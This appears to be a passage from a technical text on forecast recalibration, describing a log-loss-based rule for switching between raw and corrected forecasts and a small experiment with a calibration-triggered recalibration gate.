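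The most useful safeguard is to keep comparing the corrected forecasts with the raw ones, which needs only a running total of each one's log loss. If the corrected probabilities are right and each outcome arrives before the next forecast, the chance that the raw forecasts' total ever falls 3.0 below the corrected forecasts' total is at most 5%. This is the betting test behind some drift alarms, with the raw forecaster as the bettor. When the raw forecasts lead by 3.0, the operator can publish them and keep updating the map in the background until it is ahead again. If the forecaster is already calibrated and an updater keeps adjusting its intercept and slope with w = 0.02, the updater adds about 0.01 to the log loss per forecast, so the rule would switch to the raw forecasts after roughly 300 outcomes.

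The running total needs to be reset from time to time. Otherwise, an updater that gained 50 in log loss during a period of drift could lose 53 before the rule triggered. Feng and colleagues' limit on Type I regret complements this rule by bounding the average loss in advance.

A gate that uses only the raw forecaster's recent calibration is a weaker substitute. Liu tried one that recalibrated only if the calibration error over the last six hours exceeded a threshold. Liu set the threshold on one run of test days and applied it to another, where the average calibration error was 0.0082, compared with 0.0081 for always recalibrating and 0.0083 for never recalibrating. The error in the fitting window had a correlation of only about 0.39 with the next day's error.
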